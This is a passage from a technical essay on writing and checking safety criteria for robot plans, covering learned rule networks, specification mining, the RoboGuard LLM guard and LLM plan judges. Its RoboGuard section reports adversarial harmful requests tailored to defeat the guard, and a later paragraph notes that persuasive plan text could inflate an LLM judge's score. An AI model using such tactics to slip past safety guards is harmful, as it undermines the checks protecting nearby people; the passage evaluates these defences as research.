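*E* describes the robot in one of the text formats roboticists use to list a machine's links, joints and sensors. *T* describes the task as a set of final configurations that count as success. If the task is to stack two blocks, the set contains the sensor readings for one block resting on the other, in various positions. Each pair (*c*, *s*) gives the commands and sensor values at one moment of the run. The label *y* is a list of acceptable rules.

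If the warehouse vehicle crosses at 1.5 m/s and its controller issues ten commands a second for 8 s, the record would contain a description of the vehicle, the task "stopped at the far side", and 80 pairs of commands and sensor readings. Its label might have two entries, "distance to the person at least 4.455 m" and "time at most 10 s".

Leon and colleagues mention two sources for these labels, experts who annotate the historical data and a separate system that extracts rules by imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy demonstrated behaviour. The networks they describe therefore learn to reproduce and extend existing rules. That could still save a lot of work in a factory with hundreds of tasks, but someone or something must first discover the rules before training starts.

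### How the networks write a rule

An encoder first converts the record into numbers. It turns the text of the robot description into numbers and feeds them to a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Single readings, such as a distance or a motor current, go into a recurrent network as pairs of sensor name and value. The encoder treats commands the same way. Images first pass through a pretrained convolutional network, the usual kind for pictures. The encoder then joins the results into one block.

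From this block the system writes its rules one at a time:

1. A recurrent network reads the block and passes its state to a small network, which assigns a probability to each kind of rule statement, such as "keep at least this distance".
2. The system draws one statement according to those probabilities.
3. A second network chooses the sensor the statement refers to, such as the scanner that measures the distance to the person.
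4. A third network outputs the value, such as 4.455 m.
5. The finished statement goes back into the recurrent network, which starts on the next rule. The list ends when the system draws a statement that means "stop".

Drawing statements at random can leave out a rule even when the network gives it a high probability. If the network gives the separation rule a probability of 99% for each of the 80 commands in a crossing, and the draws are independent, the rule will be missing for at least one command in about 55% of crossings. One gap of a tenth of a second may do no harm, but engineers can avoid it altogether by always taking the most probable statement.

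Each of the three small networks has its own loss, a number that measures its error during training. For the statement and the sensor, the loss is the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. A network that assigns the correct sensor a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that assigns it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. For the value, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and labeled values. Training adjusts the weights until the combined loss stops falling.

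Squared error is an awkward choice for a safety limit because it penalizes a separation half a metre too short as much as one half a metre too long, although only the first can injure somebody. It also pulls the network towards an average when the records do not include the cause of a difference. At 2 m/s, the vehicle needs 6.28 m on a dry floor and 11.48 m on a wet one. If one record in ten comes from a wet floor and no sensor detects the water, the value with the smallest expected squared error is 6.80 m, which is 0.52 m longer than necessary on a dry floor and 4.68 m too short on a wet one. A loss that penalized short values more heavily would help, as would a sensor that detects water on the floor.

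### Moving the rules to another robot

A network trained on one vehicle may perform poorly on another with different sensors or a different task. To adapt it without new labels, Leon and colleagues give the new robot's description to a task planner, which generates sequences of commands. They use a simulator to produce the sensor readings those commands would cause. They then replace the last layers of the three networks with new layers and continue training on a mixture of the old labeled records and the new simulated ones.

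During this stage, the engineers attach an extra network, the discriminator, which learns to classify records as coming from the old robot or the new one, based on the output of the middle layers. The training pushes those layers towards features that look the same for both robots, so that rules learned on the first carry over to the second. The new loss has four parts. The first penalizes errors in predicting the old labels, and the second penalizes features that let the discriminator distinguish the robots. The third rewards confident answers on the simulated records, and the fourth, known as virtual adversarial training, penalizes answers that change when the input changes very slightly. The engineers discard the discriminator after training.

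This is a familiar way to adapt an image classifier to new pictures, where the correct labels stay the same. It is less suitable for safety limits, because the differences between two robots may require different limits. A heavier vehicle that brakes only half as hard needs 11.48 m at 2 m/s even on a dry floor. Training that hides the difference between the vehicles may also hide the reason for the longer distance. Since the simulated records have no labels, no part of the loss would penalize the mistake. The third and fourth parts reward a confident and stable answer, even if that answer is 6.28 m, which is too short for the heavier vehicle.

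### From a rule list to a verdict

After training, the system repeats the same cycle for every command. The planner supplies the upcoming commands, and the simulator predicts the resulting sensor readings. The encoder converts both, along with the descriptions of the robot and task. The networks generate a list of rules specific to this situation, a verifier checks the list, and a final component accepts or rejects the command.

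Writing a new list of rules for each command lets the values follow the circumstances. Any single rule contains a fixed number, but a network that had learned how separation depends on speed could output 2.88 m at 1 m/s and 6.28 m at 2 m/s. However, nobody can review the rules in advance, because they do not exist until the command is given. The command is also one of the network's inputs, so a risky command could lead to a laxer rule. In places the application describes this online mode as further training. If the weights did change between commands, earlier tests would be weak evidence about how the network behaves now.

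For verification, Leon and colleagues use Metric Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. In one of their examples, a car must brake when the car ahead slows down and the gap is under 15 m. They use reachability analysis to find which states the system could reach and to search for a plan that breaks the requirement. When this takes too long, they calculate the plan's robustness, a number that is positive if the plan meets a requirement and negative if the plan violates it. A plan with a higher positive value can withstand a larger disturbance before it breaks the requirement.

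### Testing the claim of "guaranteed safe execution"

Leon and colleagues list "guaranteed safe execution" first among the benefits of their design. A proof can guarantee that a plan meets a stated rule under a stated model, but the plan's safety also depends on the rule and the model themselves. In this design, a neural network supplies the rule and a simulator supplies the predictions.

Suppose the network outputs a minimum distance of 3 m for the 1.5 m/s crossing, and the simulator predicts that the vehicle will come no closer to the person than 3.6 m. The robustness is +0.6 m, so the system accepts the plan. The correct minimum is 4.455 m, so the vehicle is 0.855 m too close, even though the verifier made no calculation error. Now suppose the network outputs the correct distance, but the simulated person stands still 5 m away. The system accepts the plan again, with 0.545 m to spare.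 A real person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s would use up that margin in about a third of a second.

The verifier could catch a bad rule if it compared the rule with a separate requirement that somebody had written and trusted. The application does not specify where this requirement would come from. If engineers already have it, they can check plans against it directly, and the learned rules need only cover whatever it omits. If they don't, verification shows only that a plan agrees with the network's output.

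The design looks more useful if the checker always applies the larger of the network's distance and the one from the separation formula. The network's 3 m then has no effect at 1.5 m/s, because the formula gives 4.455 m. The network could still raise the distance in a corner where people often appear suddenly, since the records may contain that pattern and the formula does not account for it.

### Mining a rule from good and bad runs

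A *specification* is a criterion written in a formal language, so that a machine can decide whether a plan meets it. Specification mining looks for the rule itself, a step that the Intel application leaves to experts or an outside system. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods for learning rules in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In the standard task, a program is given a set of desired runs and a set of undesired ones, and must find the smallest formula that every desired run satisfies and every undesired run violates.

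The formula must be the smallest that fits, because otherwise a program could note the first difference between each good run and each bad one and join them all into one enormous rule. That rule would fit the records perfectly, but it would only restate them and would probably fail on the next run. Neider and Gavran developed one of the earliest methods, which translates the task into a logic puzzle for an automatic solver. The solver looks for a fitting formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on until it finds one, so the first formula it finds is also the smallest.

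Most of the solver-based methods in the survey guarantee that the formula fits the examples and that no smaller formula does. Neider and Roy list no guarantees for the two methods based on graph neural networks, which learn from data that may contain errors. Even the strongest guarantees cover only the examples, so a formula that is provably minimal and consistent with them can still permit a dangerous plan that nobody recorded.

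Plain linear temporal logic also works with statements that are either true or false. Somebody therefore has to define "the person is too close" before mining can start, which in the warehouse means choosing the threshold that mining was meant to find. Other methods search for the threshold as well as the formula.

#### Five crossings

Suppose the warehouse has records of five crossings at 1 m/s. Three ended well, and the closest distances between vehicle and person were 3.1, 3.4 and 4.0 m. In the other two, the closest distances were 2.2 and 2.6 m, and a supervisor had to press the emergency stop. The engineers use a *template*, a rule with a gap for a number: "always keep at least *θ* metres from the person". With any *θ* above 2.6 m and up to 3.1 m, the rule accepts the three good crossings and rejects the two bad ones.

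The records give no reason to prefer one of these values, but the choice affects how later crossings are judged. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, the next failure has a one-in-three chance of having a larger closest distance than both recorded failures, and a threshold just above 2.6 m would then accept it. The next good run has a one-in-four chance of having a smaller closest distance than all three recorded good runs, and a threshold of 3.1 m would then reject it. With 99 recorded good runs instead of three, that chance would fall to one in a hundred. Engineers who fear a false acceptance more than a false rejection should choose 3.1 m and collect more good runs.

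The separation formula requires 2.88 m at 1 m/s, which lies inside the interval and mildly supports both the formula and the records. But the template doesn't include speed, so the same rule would still require about 3 m at 2 m/s, where the vehicle needs 6.28 m. No search through the five crossings can reveal that speed matters, because they all took place at the same speed.

A sixth record could make every threshold imperfect. Suppose the supervisor also stopped a run with a closest distance of 3.5 m. For data with errors, Neider and Roy describe a loss equal to the share of runs that a rule misclassifies:

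loss = (desired runs that violate the rule + undesired runs that satisfy it) / all runs

A threshold between 2.6 and 3.1 m misclassifies only the new failure, for a loss of 1/6. A threshold between 3.5 and 4.0 m rejects all three failures but also two good runs, for a loss of 2/6. The program would therefore choose the lower range and accept a run that a supervisor had to stop. If a false acceptance counted three times as much as a false rejection, the higher range would have the lower loss. Before changing any weights, somebody should find out why the supervisor stopped the run, because the cause may have had nothing to do with distance, such as a box falling off a shelf.

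#### Searching for the form of the rule

When nobody knows the template, the program has to search for the form of the rule as well as its numbers. In a decision tree, each branching point applies one short test to the run, and the complete rule is the path of tests that leads to an "acceptable" end point. With crossings at several speeds, a tree might first separate runs above and below 1.2 m/s and then apply a different distance threshold to each group. The tree is easy to read, but it replaces a smooth relation between speed and distance with steps, so a distance that suits 1.5 m/s may be too short for 2 m/s. An evolutionary search starts with many random formulas, keeps those that best separate good runs from bad ones, exchanges parts between them, and repeats. It can find unexpected forms, including long formulas that fit the recorded runs only by chance.

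Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, use Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good candidates with few trials. They represent every formula as a point in a space, with formulas close together if they behave alike on typical signals. From the scores so far, the program predicts which point is worth trying next, taking into account both the expected score and the uncertainty. It then looks up the nearest formula in a database of millions, scores it on the recorded runs, and repeats. The score is

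*G* = (mean robustness of regular runs − mean robustness of anomalous runs) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

For the template "always at least *θ* metres", the robustness of a run is its closest distance minus *θ*. With *θ* = 3 m, the three good crossings have robustness 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, and the two original failures have −0.8 and −0.4. The means are 0.5 and −0.6, which gives a *G* of about 1.9. With *θ* = 10 m, all five runs fail the rule, but both means drop by 7 m and *G* stays at about 1.9. For a rule of this form, *G* measures how well distance separates the good runs from the bad ones, but it does not depend on the threshold. A second step has to set the threshold, for example by counting misclassified runs.

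The database is also coarse, because Saveri and Bortolussi fill the gaps in their templates with only ten evenly spaced values from −4 to 4. If the warehouse distances were entered in metres, two neighbouring values would be 2.22 and 3.11, and neither fits all five crossings. Looking up formulas works well but not perfectly. In 1,000 trial searches, the median similarity between the target formula and the best match was 0.90 for formulas with up to five components and 0.85 for those with 16 to 20. They organize the database to favour short formulas, which people understand more easily. Their labelled runs contain both regular and anomalous behaviour, and they report better results than earlier methods on several classification tasks.

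#### A wrong rule that fits

*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) shows a mined rule that is wrong at first and then improves. It uses FrozenLake, a simple computer game in which a player crosses a grid to reach a goal and must avoid holes in the ice. At each step, the mining program receives only the coordinates of the player, the goal and three holes. Nobody tells it what a move is or that holes are bad. It first works out that a move adds 1 to a coordinate or subtracts 1 from it. Then it searches for one rule about what must eventually happen and another about what must never happen.

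From two successful runs and two that ended in a hole, the program correctly learned that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also learned an incorrect safety rule, that the player must never move up. This rule perfectly separates the successful runs from the failed ones but is unrelated to danger. A preference for small formulas would not have removed it, because it is shorter than the correct rule.

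The researchers then generated a controller that obeyed both rules, but it moved the player straight down into a hole. With this failure added to the records, the program replaced the ban on moving up with a rule to avoid two of the holes. The next controller avoided those two but moved the player into the third. After one more round, the safety rule covered all three holes, and the controller won consistently. Because the final rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, it also works on boards with the holes in different places. Across the simple games they tested, Kouteili and colleagues report perfect win rates on new configurations after at most 20 examples, an order of magnitude fewer than the other methods in their comparison needed.

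Those results come from small games with exact coordinates, whereas a warehouse scanner's measurements contain errors and a person can change direction. The way the program learned the right rule is a greater obstacle. It had to fall twice more before it corrected itself, which was harmless in a game, but similar failures by a warehouse vehicle could injure someone. Engineers could let a simulated vehicle fail instead, or use a padded dummy, but then the rule would depend on how well the simulation or the dummy imitates people.

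### Safe runs and the habits in them

Most real records contain few failures or none. Neider and Roy point out that for self-driving cars and medical devices, collecting bad examples may be impossible or put people at risk. With only good examples, the mining task has no sensible answer, because the smallest rule that fits them is "true", which permits everything. In the warehouse, a minimum distance of zero fits all three good crossings.

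Roy and colleagues dealt with this by looking for the strictest rule. Their method considers only formulas that are within a size limit and that every good run satisfies, and looks for one that none of the others is stricter than. For the warehouse template, this gives 3.1 m, the closest distance in any good run.

That number may reflect habit instead of danger. Perhaps drivers steered the vehicle by hand in those runs and followed a painted line that happens to lie about 3 m from the walkway. A checker with a limit of 3.1 m would then reject a crossing at 1 m/s with 3 m of clearance, although 2.88 m is enough. The opposite error, a limit that is too small, is more dangerous. If the three runs had taken place at 2 m/s, 3.1 m would be less than half the required distance. The runs would have ended well only because the people nearby stood still or stepped aside, but the records would look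 the same as in the first case.

Constraint inference gets more information from demonstrations by assuming something about what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose a driver moving at 1.5 m/s could cross the aisle directly, covering 12 m in 8 s, but instead takes a 15 m route around the front of the loading dock, which takes 10 s. If drivers want to save time, the extra two seconds suggest that something on the direct route is off limits. If the direct route passes through three floor areas, A, B and C, and other drivers regularly cross A and C, the forbidden area is probably B. If nobody else has driven through any of them, all three remain possible.

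The method could uncover an unspoken rule that everyone follows, such as keeping clear of the loading dock. But it can mistake the driver's motive. The driver may have avoided a rough patch of floor that would not trouble the automatic vehicle, or gone round to greet a colleague. If a driver takes a pointless detour on one trip in ten, one detour is weak evidence of a rule. Five pointless detours in five trips would have a probability of only 1 in 100,000 if the trips were independent. The same driver's trips usually aren't, because people repeat pointless habits as consistently as they follow safety rules. Detours by several drivers on different shifts are much better evidence, and asking one of them for the reason is better still.

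### Whether to learn the rule or only its numbers

If physics or law already determines the form of a criterion, it makes more sense to use the records only to estimate its parameters. Engineers can measure every quantity in the separation formula without waiting for an accident. If the weakest of 60 braking tests on the warehouse floor has a deceleration of 0.9 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s², the required separation at 2 m/s rises from 6.28 to 6.86 m. The engineers still need a margin, because even if later stops resemble the tested ones, the next has a one-in-61 chance of being weaker than all 60. But every test directly measures the deceleration they need, and the result applies at every speed for which that braking figure holds.

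Learning the whole rule is worthwhile when people can recognize bad behaviour but cannot say in advance what distinguishes it. A plausible example is a load that shifts before it falls. The vehicle may record a characteristic combination of tilt and motor current several seconds before the fall, and nobody would think to write a rule about it. Engineers can provoke such failures with sandbags in an empty aisle to collect bad examples, which they could not safely do with people. They can also test the learned rule on loads that were not used to learn it.

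A learned rule is safest when added to the hand-written ones, so that a plan must pass both. If the rule about shifting loads is wrong, the vehicle will sometimes refuse a crossing it could have made, but the rule cannot permit a crossing that the separation formula forbids. However, if the vehicle is already in the aisle, a mistaken refusal could leave it standing in the way. The engineers should therefore apply the learned rule before the vehicle sets off, and let it interrupt a crossing only if the fallback plan brings the vehicle to a safe place.

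## Generating criteria with language models

A hand-written criterion works when its author knows in advance what to measure. The separation formula uses the vehicle's speed, the distance to the person and a few constants, so it applies in any aisle. The rule "Do not harm anyone" doesn't specify what to measure. Leaving a pallet against a wall is harmless, but leaving it in front of a fire door could trap people. Similarly, the knife in the tests by Zhang and colleagues was dangerous only because a child was nearby. Engineers can keep adding rules, but a robot that moves between buildings will encounter combinations of objects and surroundings that nobody listed.

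Language models contain some knowledge about fire doors, knives and children, which engineers can use in two ways. The model can write a specification for a particular scene, which an ordinary program then enforces, or it can score the plan against a written rubric. Both methods can make mistakes, but people can read and test a specification before relying on it, whereas the rubric method relies on the model's output to decide whether each plan is acceptable.

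### From a general rule to a formula

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with RoboGuard, a guard for robots that use a language model as their planner. Before the robot starts, engineers give the guard a few general rules and a description of the robot's commands. During operation, the robot's mapping software supplies a scene graph, a map drawn as a network of regions and objects. Links between regions show where the robot can drive, and links between objects and regions show where it can reach each object.

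The guard's own language model works through the rules one at a time and writes down what each one requires in this particular map. It never sees the user's request, so a cleverly worded request cannot influence the criteria. It writes them in linear temporal logic, with the robot's commands and the places on the map as vocabulary. Suppose the warehouse map shows a dock, an aisle and a far side, with a person linked to the aisle. For the rule "do not harm anyone", the model might write

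G(!goto(aisle))

where G means "always" and ! means "not", so the vehicle must never go to the aisle. For a rule against blocking the dock, it might write

G(goto(dock) → F(!goto(dock)))

where F means "eventually", so the vehicle must leave the dock after every visit. The guard joins the formulas for all the rules with "and", and a plan has to satisfy every one of them.

In the second stage, a program that uses no language model converts the combined formula into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows, and feeds it the plan one command at a time. For the aisle formula, the automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there unless the plan contains "goto(aisle)", which makes it reject the plan whatever follows. If the automaton accepts the complete plan, the robot may execute it. Otherwise, the guard replaces it. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the replacement as a plan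 that follows the original as far as safety permits, but the algorithm they print returns either the whole proposal or the safety formula alone. If it returns only the aisle formula, the robot can comply by standing still, because its only instruction is never to enter the aisle.

This vocabulary is too coarse for some of the warehouse decisions. The crossings at 2, 1.5 and 1 m/s all consist of the same commands, so the guard must accept all three or refuse all three. The dock formula has no time limit, so a vehicle could block the dock for an hour and still comply by leaving afterwards. The map shows where the person is at one moment, but not where they could walk during the crossing. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this logic may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics matter for safety. In the warehouse, the guard could keep the vehicle away from a blocked fire door, but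 determining how fast the vehicle may cross would still require the separation formula.

### What the tests and the theorem establish

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They worded each in ten ways and tried all 70 requests in a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor environment, for a total of 210 simulated trials per condition. The guard's three rules were to respect privacy, not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. Both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

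In the strongest test with requests prepared in advance, the robot executed unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without the guard and 2.3% with it, a drop from about 194 trials to about five. It completed all the safe tasks in both cases. When the requests were tailored to the guard using full knowledge of its formulas and map, the rate of unsafe execution with the guard rose to 5.2%. The researchers also ran 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, and the guard stopped all of them. However, even if those trials were independent, a guard that failed 8% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 35.

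The perfect score on safe tasks is less informative than it looks because none of the ten indoor tasks required the robot to work close to a person. The tasks included inspecting a plant, counting chairs and checking whether a television was broken. A guard that banned every region with a person in it would probably have passed most of them, but it would be useless in a busy warehouse.

In a separate test in office buildings, stopping the guard's model from reasoning step by step before it wrote its formulas raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. Sampling the model's output more randomly had no effect when the model reasoned first, but without the reasoning it raised the rate further, to 25.7%.

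The rules are also easy to replace. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule, since the robot has to look for victims, and added one against obstructing first responders. With these rules, the guard reduced the share of unsafe plans from 97.5% to 2.5%. Nobody had to rewrite the formulas by hand, which is the main advantage of generating them.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the guard's output satisfies the generated safety formula, whatever the planner proposes. As with the Intel design, this does not show that the formula is right. If a person stands in aisle 3 and the model writes a formula that bans aisle 2, the guard will pass a plan to drive into aisle 3 and the theorem will still hold. It also holds when the model writes no restriction at all. In one trial on the real robot, the map was empty at first, so the guard imposed no constraint and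 let the robot explore. It added a constraint once the robot had found a person. This is reasonable if the robot detects people in time, but the theorem does not guarantee the safety of a person who is missing from the map.

Because enforcement is proven, Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the formulas. The model missed some restrictions because they involved complicated timing and others because they depended on subtle meanings, for example that a hammer can also be a weapon.

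### How often models translate rules correctly

Other researchers have measured the translation step separately, by giving a model a sentence and comparing its formula with a known correct one. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) counted a translation as correct if exactly the same sequences of events satisfied both formulas, even if the two looked different. Their test contains 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. With instructions but no worked examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly and GPT-5.5 62.8%. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised these scores to 69.0% and 66.8%.

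A program generated the formulas at random, which made many of them stranger than anything a warehouse would need, with up to nine nested temporal operators. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, while sentence length mattered much less. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because its sentences used abstract symbols such as "prop_1" instead of real places and objects. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the symbols with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% right. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may well do better.

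The rest of their system was far more reliable. When a requirement was translated correctly and the software supported it, the system could build a controller in 97.3% of cases, and every controller it built satisfied its formula.

A program can easily check whether a formula is well formed, but this reveals little about its meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system whose output was well formed 93.7% of the time but had the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. The older general models in the same comparison, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 7% to 15% of the time. The researchers also checked whether some sequence of events could satisfy each formula and whether the formula ruled anything out. The system's output passed all these checks 86.2% of the time, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong.

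*LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for Mistral-7B, a small model. Forcing the output to follow the logic's grammar and supplying relevant examples raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7% to about 40%.

A formula can also have the right logical structure but refer to the wrong things. A person may ask a robot to take the "bookbag" to "shipping" when its software defines only a "backpack" and a "loading_dock". *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) attributes the near-perfect scores of earlier systems partly to tests that ignored the step of matching the person's words to the software's terms.

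*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured how often formulas had the right logical structure and the right names, using a warehouse vocabulary. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time, but only 38.8% of its formulas were correct when the names also had to match. GinSign reached 95.0% by using a small classifier to choose first the action and then objects of a type that fits it. A "deliver" action, for instance, needs an item and a location, so the classifier cannot choose a location as the item. GinSign does not yet handle numbers or time limits, so it cannot translate "cross within 10 s".

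RoboGuard had a low failure rate even though its guard used GPT-4o, one of the weaker translators in these results, probably because it mostly needs short formulas that forbid entering a region. Its prompt instructs the model to write several simple constraints rather than one combined constraint. A wrong formula can also stop a harmful plan, for example by banning more regions than necessary, and the safe tasks were too easy to reveal such errors often. RoboGuard's success therefore does not show that a model could reliably write the separation rule, which includes speeds and distances.

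### Written rule sets for robots

RoboGuard takes its general rules from an engineer, but a language model can also write them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Google DeepMind, 2025) studies this approach. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model consults when deciding what the robot should do. The best-known early example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (1942), which put avoiding harm to humans above obeying orders, and obeying orders above the robot's own survival. The researchers generated constitutions automatically, along with a set of test questions named ASIMOV. They then had models amend the rules, which brought answers to the test questions closer to the desired ones for both generated and human-written constitutions.

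The amendments tended to make the rules more general. A rule about objects that could injure somebody covers hammers as well as knives, but it also leaves more for the model to interpret in each scene. A program could almost check "Do not leave a knife within a child's reach", while "avoid creating hazards" brings back the original problem. As in specification mining, the new wording may also fit the test questions and fail elsewhere, so engineers should score it on scenes that were not used to make the amendments.

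### Scoring a plan against a rubric

Some criteria are hard to express as a formula at all, such as whether a plan has a sensible level of detail. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used language models as judges of such qualities. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and the plans came from software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as web research. The plan-quality judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave scores from 0 to 3 based on these criteria:

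- The plan divides the goal into the smallest set of subtasks that the agent can act on.
- It uses the most suitable available tool for each step.
- It is neither too vague nor too detailed.
- If the agent changed its plan, the new plan deals with the reason for the change.

To compare the judge with humans, Jia and colleagues merged the two middle scores. The judge then agreed with the human score on 69.5% of the test runs. Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the original scale, 96.6% of the judge's scores were within one point of the human's. That is good enough for comparing versions of a planner, but a checker has to accept or reject each plan, and a one-point error can reverse that decision if a plan needs a 2 to pass.

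Human annotators had marked 281 errors in the test runs, and only 14 of them concerned plan quality. The judge found ten of the 14 but also raised 17 alarms that did not match an annotated plan error. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the annotators had missed some real errors. Measured against the annotations, the judge classified 92.5% of the errors correctly, while a judge that never raised an alarm would have scored 95.0%. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate the rate of missed errors precisely.

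The judge was not very consistent either. When Jia and colleagues ran it five times on the same recordings, its scores typically varied by about half a point on the four-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all runs match, was 0.63. It rose to 0.81 after a program rewrote the judge's instructions to make the scoring rules more explicit. Higher agreement does not show that the scores are correct, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

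The six specialized judges, each assigned one quality, together found 95% of the annotated errors, while a single judge asked about every quality found at most 55%. These judges read recordings of finished runs, which included what went wrong. A checker has to decide before the robot moves, so it has less information. Unlike RoboGuard's model, a plan judge also has to read the planner's text, so a persuasive description of a bad plan might raise the plan's score.

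Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, applied a simpler rubric to robot plans. They had each language model plan each underwater vehicle mission five times, and assessed whether earlier steps met each step's preconditions, whether the plan would complete the mission, and whether it contained redundant or contradictory steps.

| Model | Mission | Preconditions met | Mission completed | No redundant or contradictory steps |
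|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | Inspection | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Inspection | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | Inspection | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama3 | Inspection and anode test | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Inspection and anode test | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS | Inspection and anode test | 40% | 40% | 80% |

These results measure how well the models plan, and Ellis and colleagues give no figures for agreement between graders, so the table is no evidence that a model could apply the rubric. It does show why the scores should not be averaged. On the harder mission, four of GPT-OSS's five plans had no redundant or contradictory steps, but only two met their preconditions. A plan that the vehicle cannot carry out should fail outright, even if its steps are consistent and none are redundant. The first two criteria correspond to executability and validity. If engineers have described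 the actions formally, a program can decide both exactly, and a model judge would be needed only for the third.

In another part of the study, the models did have to apply a written criterion. They compared a vehicle's equipment with a mission's requirements and decided whether the mission was fully possible, partly possible or impossible. GPT-OSS was right in every run when it had the list of requirements. Without the list, it was right in only two of five runs for a vehicle that could do part of the mission, and it usually erred by declaring the whole mission possible although the vehicle had no manipulator. A model used as a judge therefore needs to be given the relevant facts. If the equipment and requirements are both listed, a few lines of ordinary code could make the same comparison.

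### Reviewing a generated criterion

A generated formula needs review before a checker uses it, and the reviewer can begin by translating it back into words. Bayat and colleagues' software does this with fixed templates, which turn the "always" operator into the word "always" every time. The software also displays a language model's explanation, but the user confirms only the template translation. This is sensible because a model paraphrasing a faulty formula might leave out the fault and return the sentence the user expected.

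Suppose the warehouse manager writes, "If someone is in the aisle, keep the vehicle out until the aisle is clear", and a model returns

person → (!vehicle U clear)

where U means "until". Translated back, this becomes "if a person is in the aisle, then the vehicle is not in the aisle until the aisle is clear". Most people would approve it, although the formula has two faults. The reviewer can find both by trying plans with obvious verdicts:

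| What happens | Correct verdict | Model's formula | With "always" added | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aisle stays empty and the vehicle crosses | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A person is there at the start and leaves at 5 s; the vehicle enters at 6 s | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A person enters at 3 s and stays; the vehicle enters at 4 s | Reject | **Accept** | Reject | Reject |
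| A person is there the whole time and the vehicle waits | Accept | **Reject** | **Reject** | Accept |

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment of the plan, so it doesn't cover anyone who arrives later. Adding "always" fixes that but leaves the second fault, which is that "until" in this logic requires the aisle to become clear eventually. The checker would therefore reject a plan in which the vehicle waits for a person who never leaves. The corrected formula, G(person → !vehicle), is also the simplest. It requires the vehicle to stay out of the aisle whenever a person is in it.

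Test plans can reveal wrong names too. If the rule concerns aisle 3, one plan should send the vehicle into aisle 3 while somebody is there. The benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* includes sample traces for testing formulas in this way.

Testing the existing formulas can miss a rule that the model never wrote. Reviewers should therefore start from the list of hazards, build a scene for each, and check that the generated criteria reject a plan that would cause it. For example, a pallet might be bound for the fire door, or a rack might hide the side aisle. Reviewers should then remove the hazard and confirm that the restriction disappears, since a guard that bans the aisle whether or not anyone is there is too strict. Generating the criteria several times for the same scene also helps. If a restriction appears in only some of the runs, the safest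 choice is to keep it, because joining another formula with "and" can never permit a plan that the others forbid. However, keeping it can cause more false rejections, and every run may miss the same hazard, so someone who works in the warehouse should also read the criteria for a few scenes and look for missing rules.

RoboGuard writes its formulas while the robot is operating, so nobody can review each one before it takes effect. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by reviewing a pattern once, such as "never enter a region that contains a person", and letting ordinary code fill in the region from the map. The model then only has to add restrictions for dangers that the code cannot recognize, such as the hammer. If the model misses a danger, the reviewed patterns still apply.

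## Checking a plan and handling a rejection

A checker can test a plan in several ways, some of which prove more than others. Replaying the plan against a model of its actions proves that each step is possible after the ones before it. Simulation shows that the plan worked in the sampled cases. A stronger check uses *reachable sets*, which contain every state that the vehicle and the people around it could occupy at a given time. Passing this check proves that nobody can collide with the vehicle while it is moving, as long as everyone stays within stated limits on their motion. Stronger checks need more information about the surroundings and reject more plans.

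### Replaying the actions

The best-known program for replaying plans is VAL, which researchers built to check the entries in an international planning competition. It reads a description of the possible actions, a starting state, a goal, and the plan, then steps through the plan to test whether every precondition holds and the plan reaches the goal. It would reject the faulty delivery plan "drive, load, unload" at the loading step. It can also report which precondition failed, which a planner can use to repair the plan.

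A replay takes little computation because it needs only one pass through the plan, but it checks only what the model contains. If the model omits the battery, a plan that drains it halfway across the aisle will pass. People are harder to include because the state in such a model normally changes only through the plan's own actions. If crossing the aisle requires it to be clear, and it is clear at the start, it stays clear throughout the replay unless an action in the plan puts a person there, even though someone could walk into the real aisle at any time.

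### Simulating the surroundings

A simulator can include people who move on their own. It needs a physical model of the vehicle and a probabilistic model of how people behave. It runs the plan many times, sampling people's behavior from that model each time, and records which runs met the criteria. It can also include effects that are hard to treat in a proof, such as a swaying load or a wheel slipping on dust.

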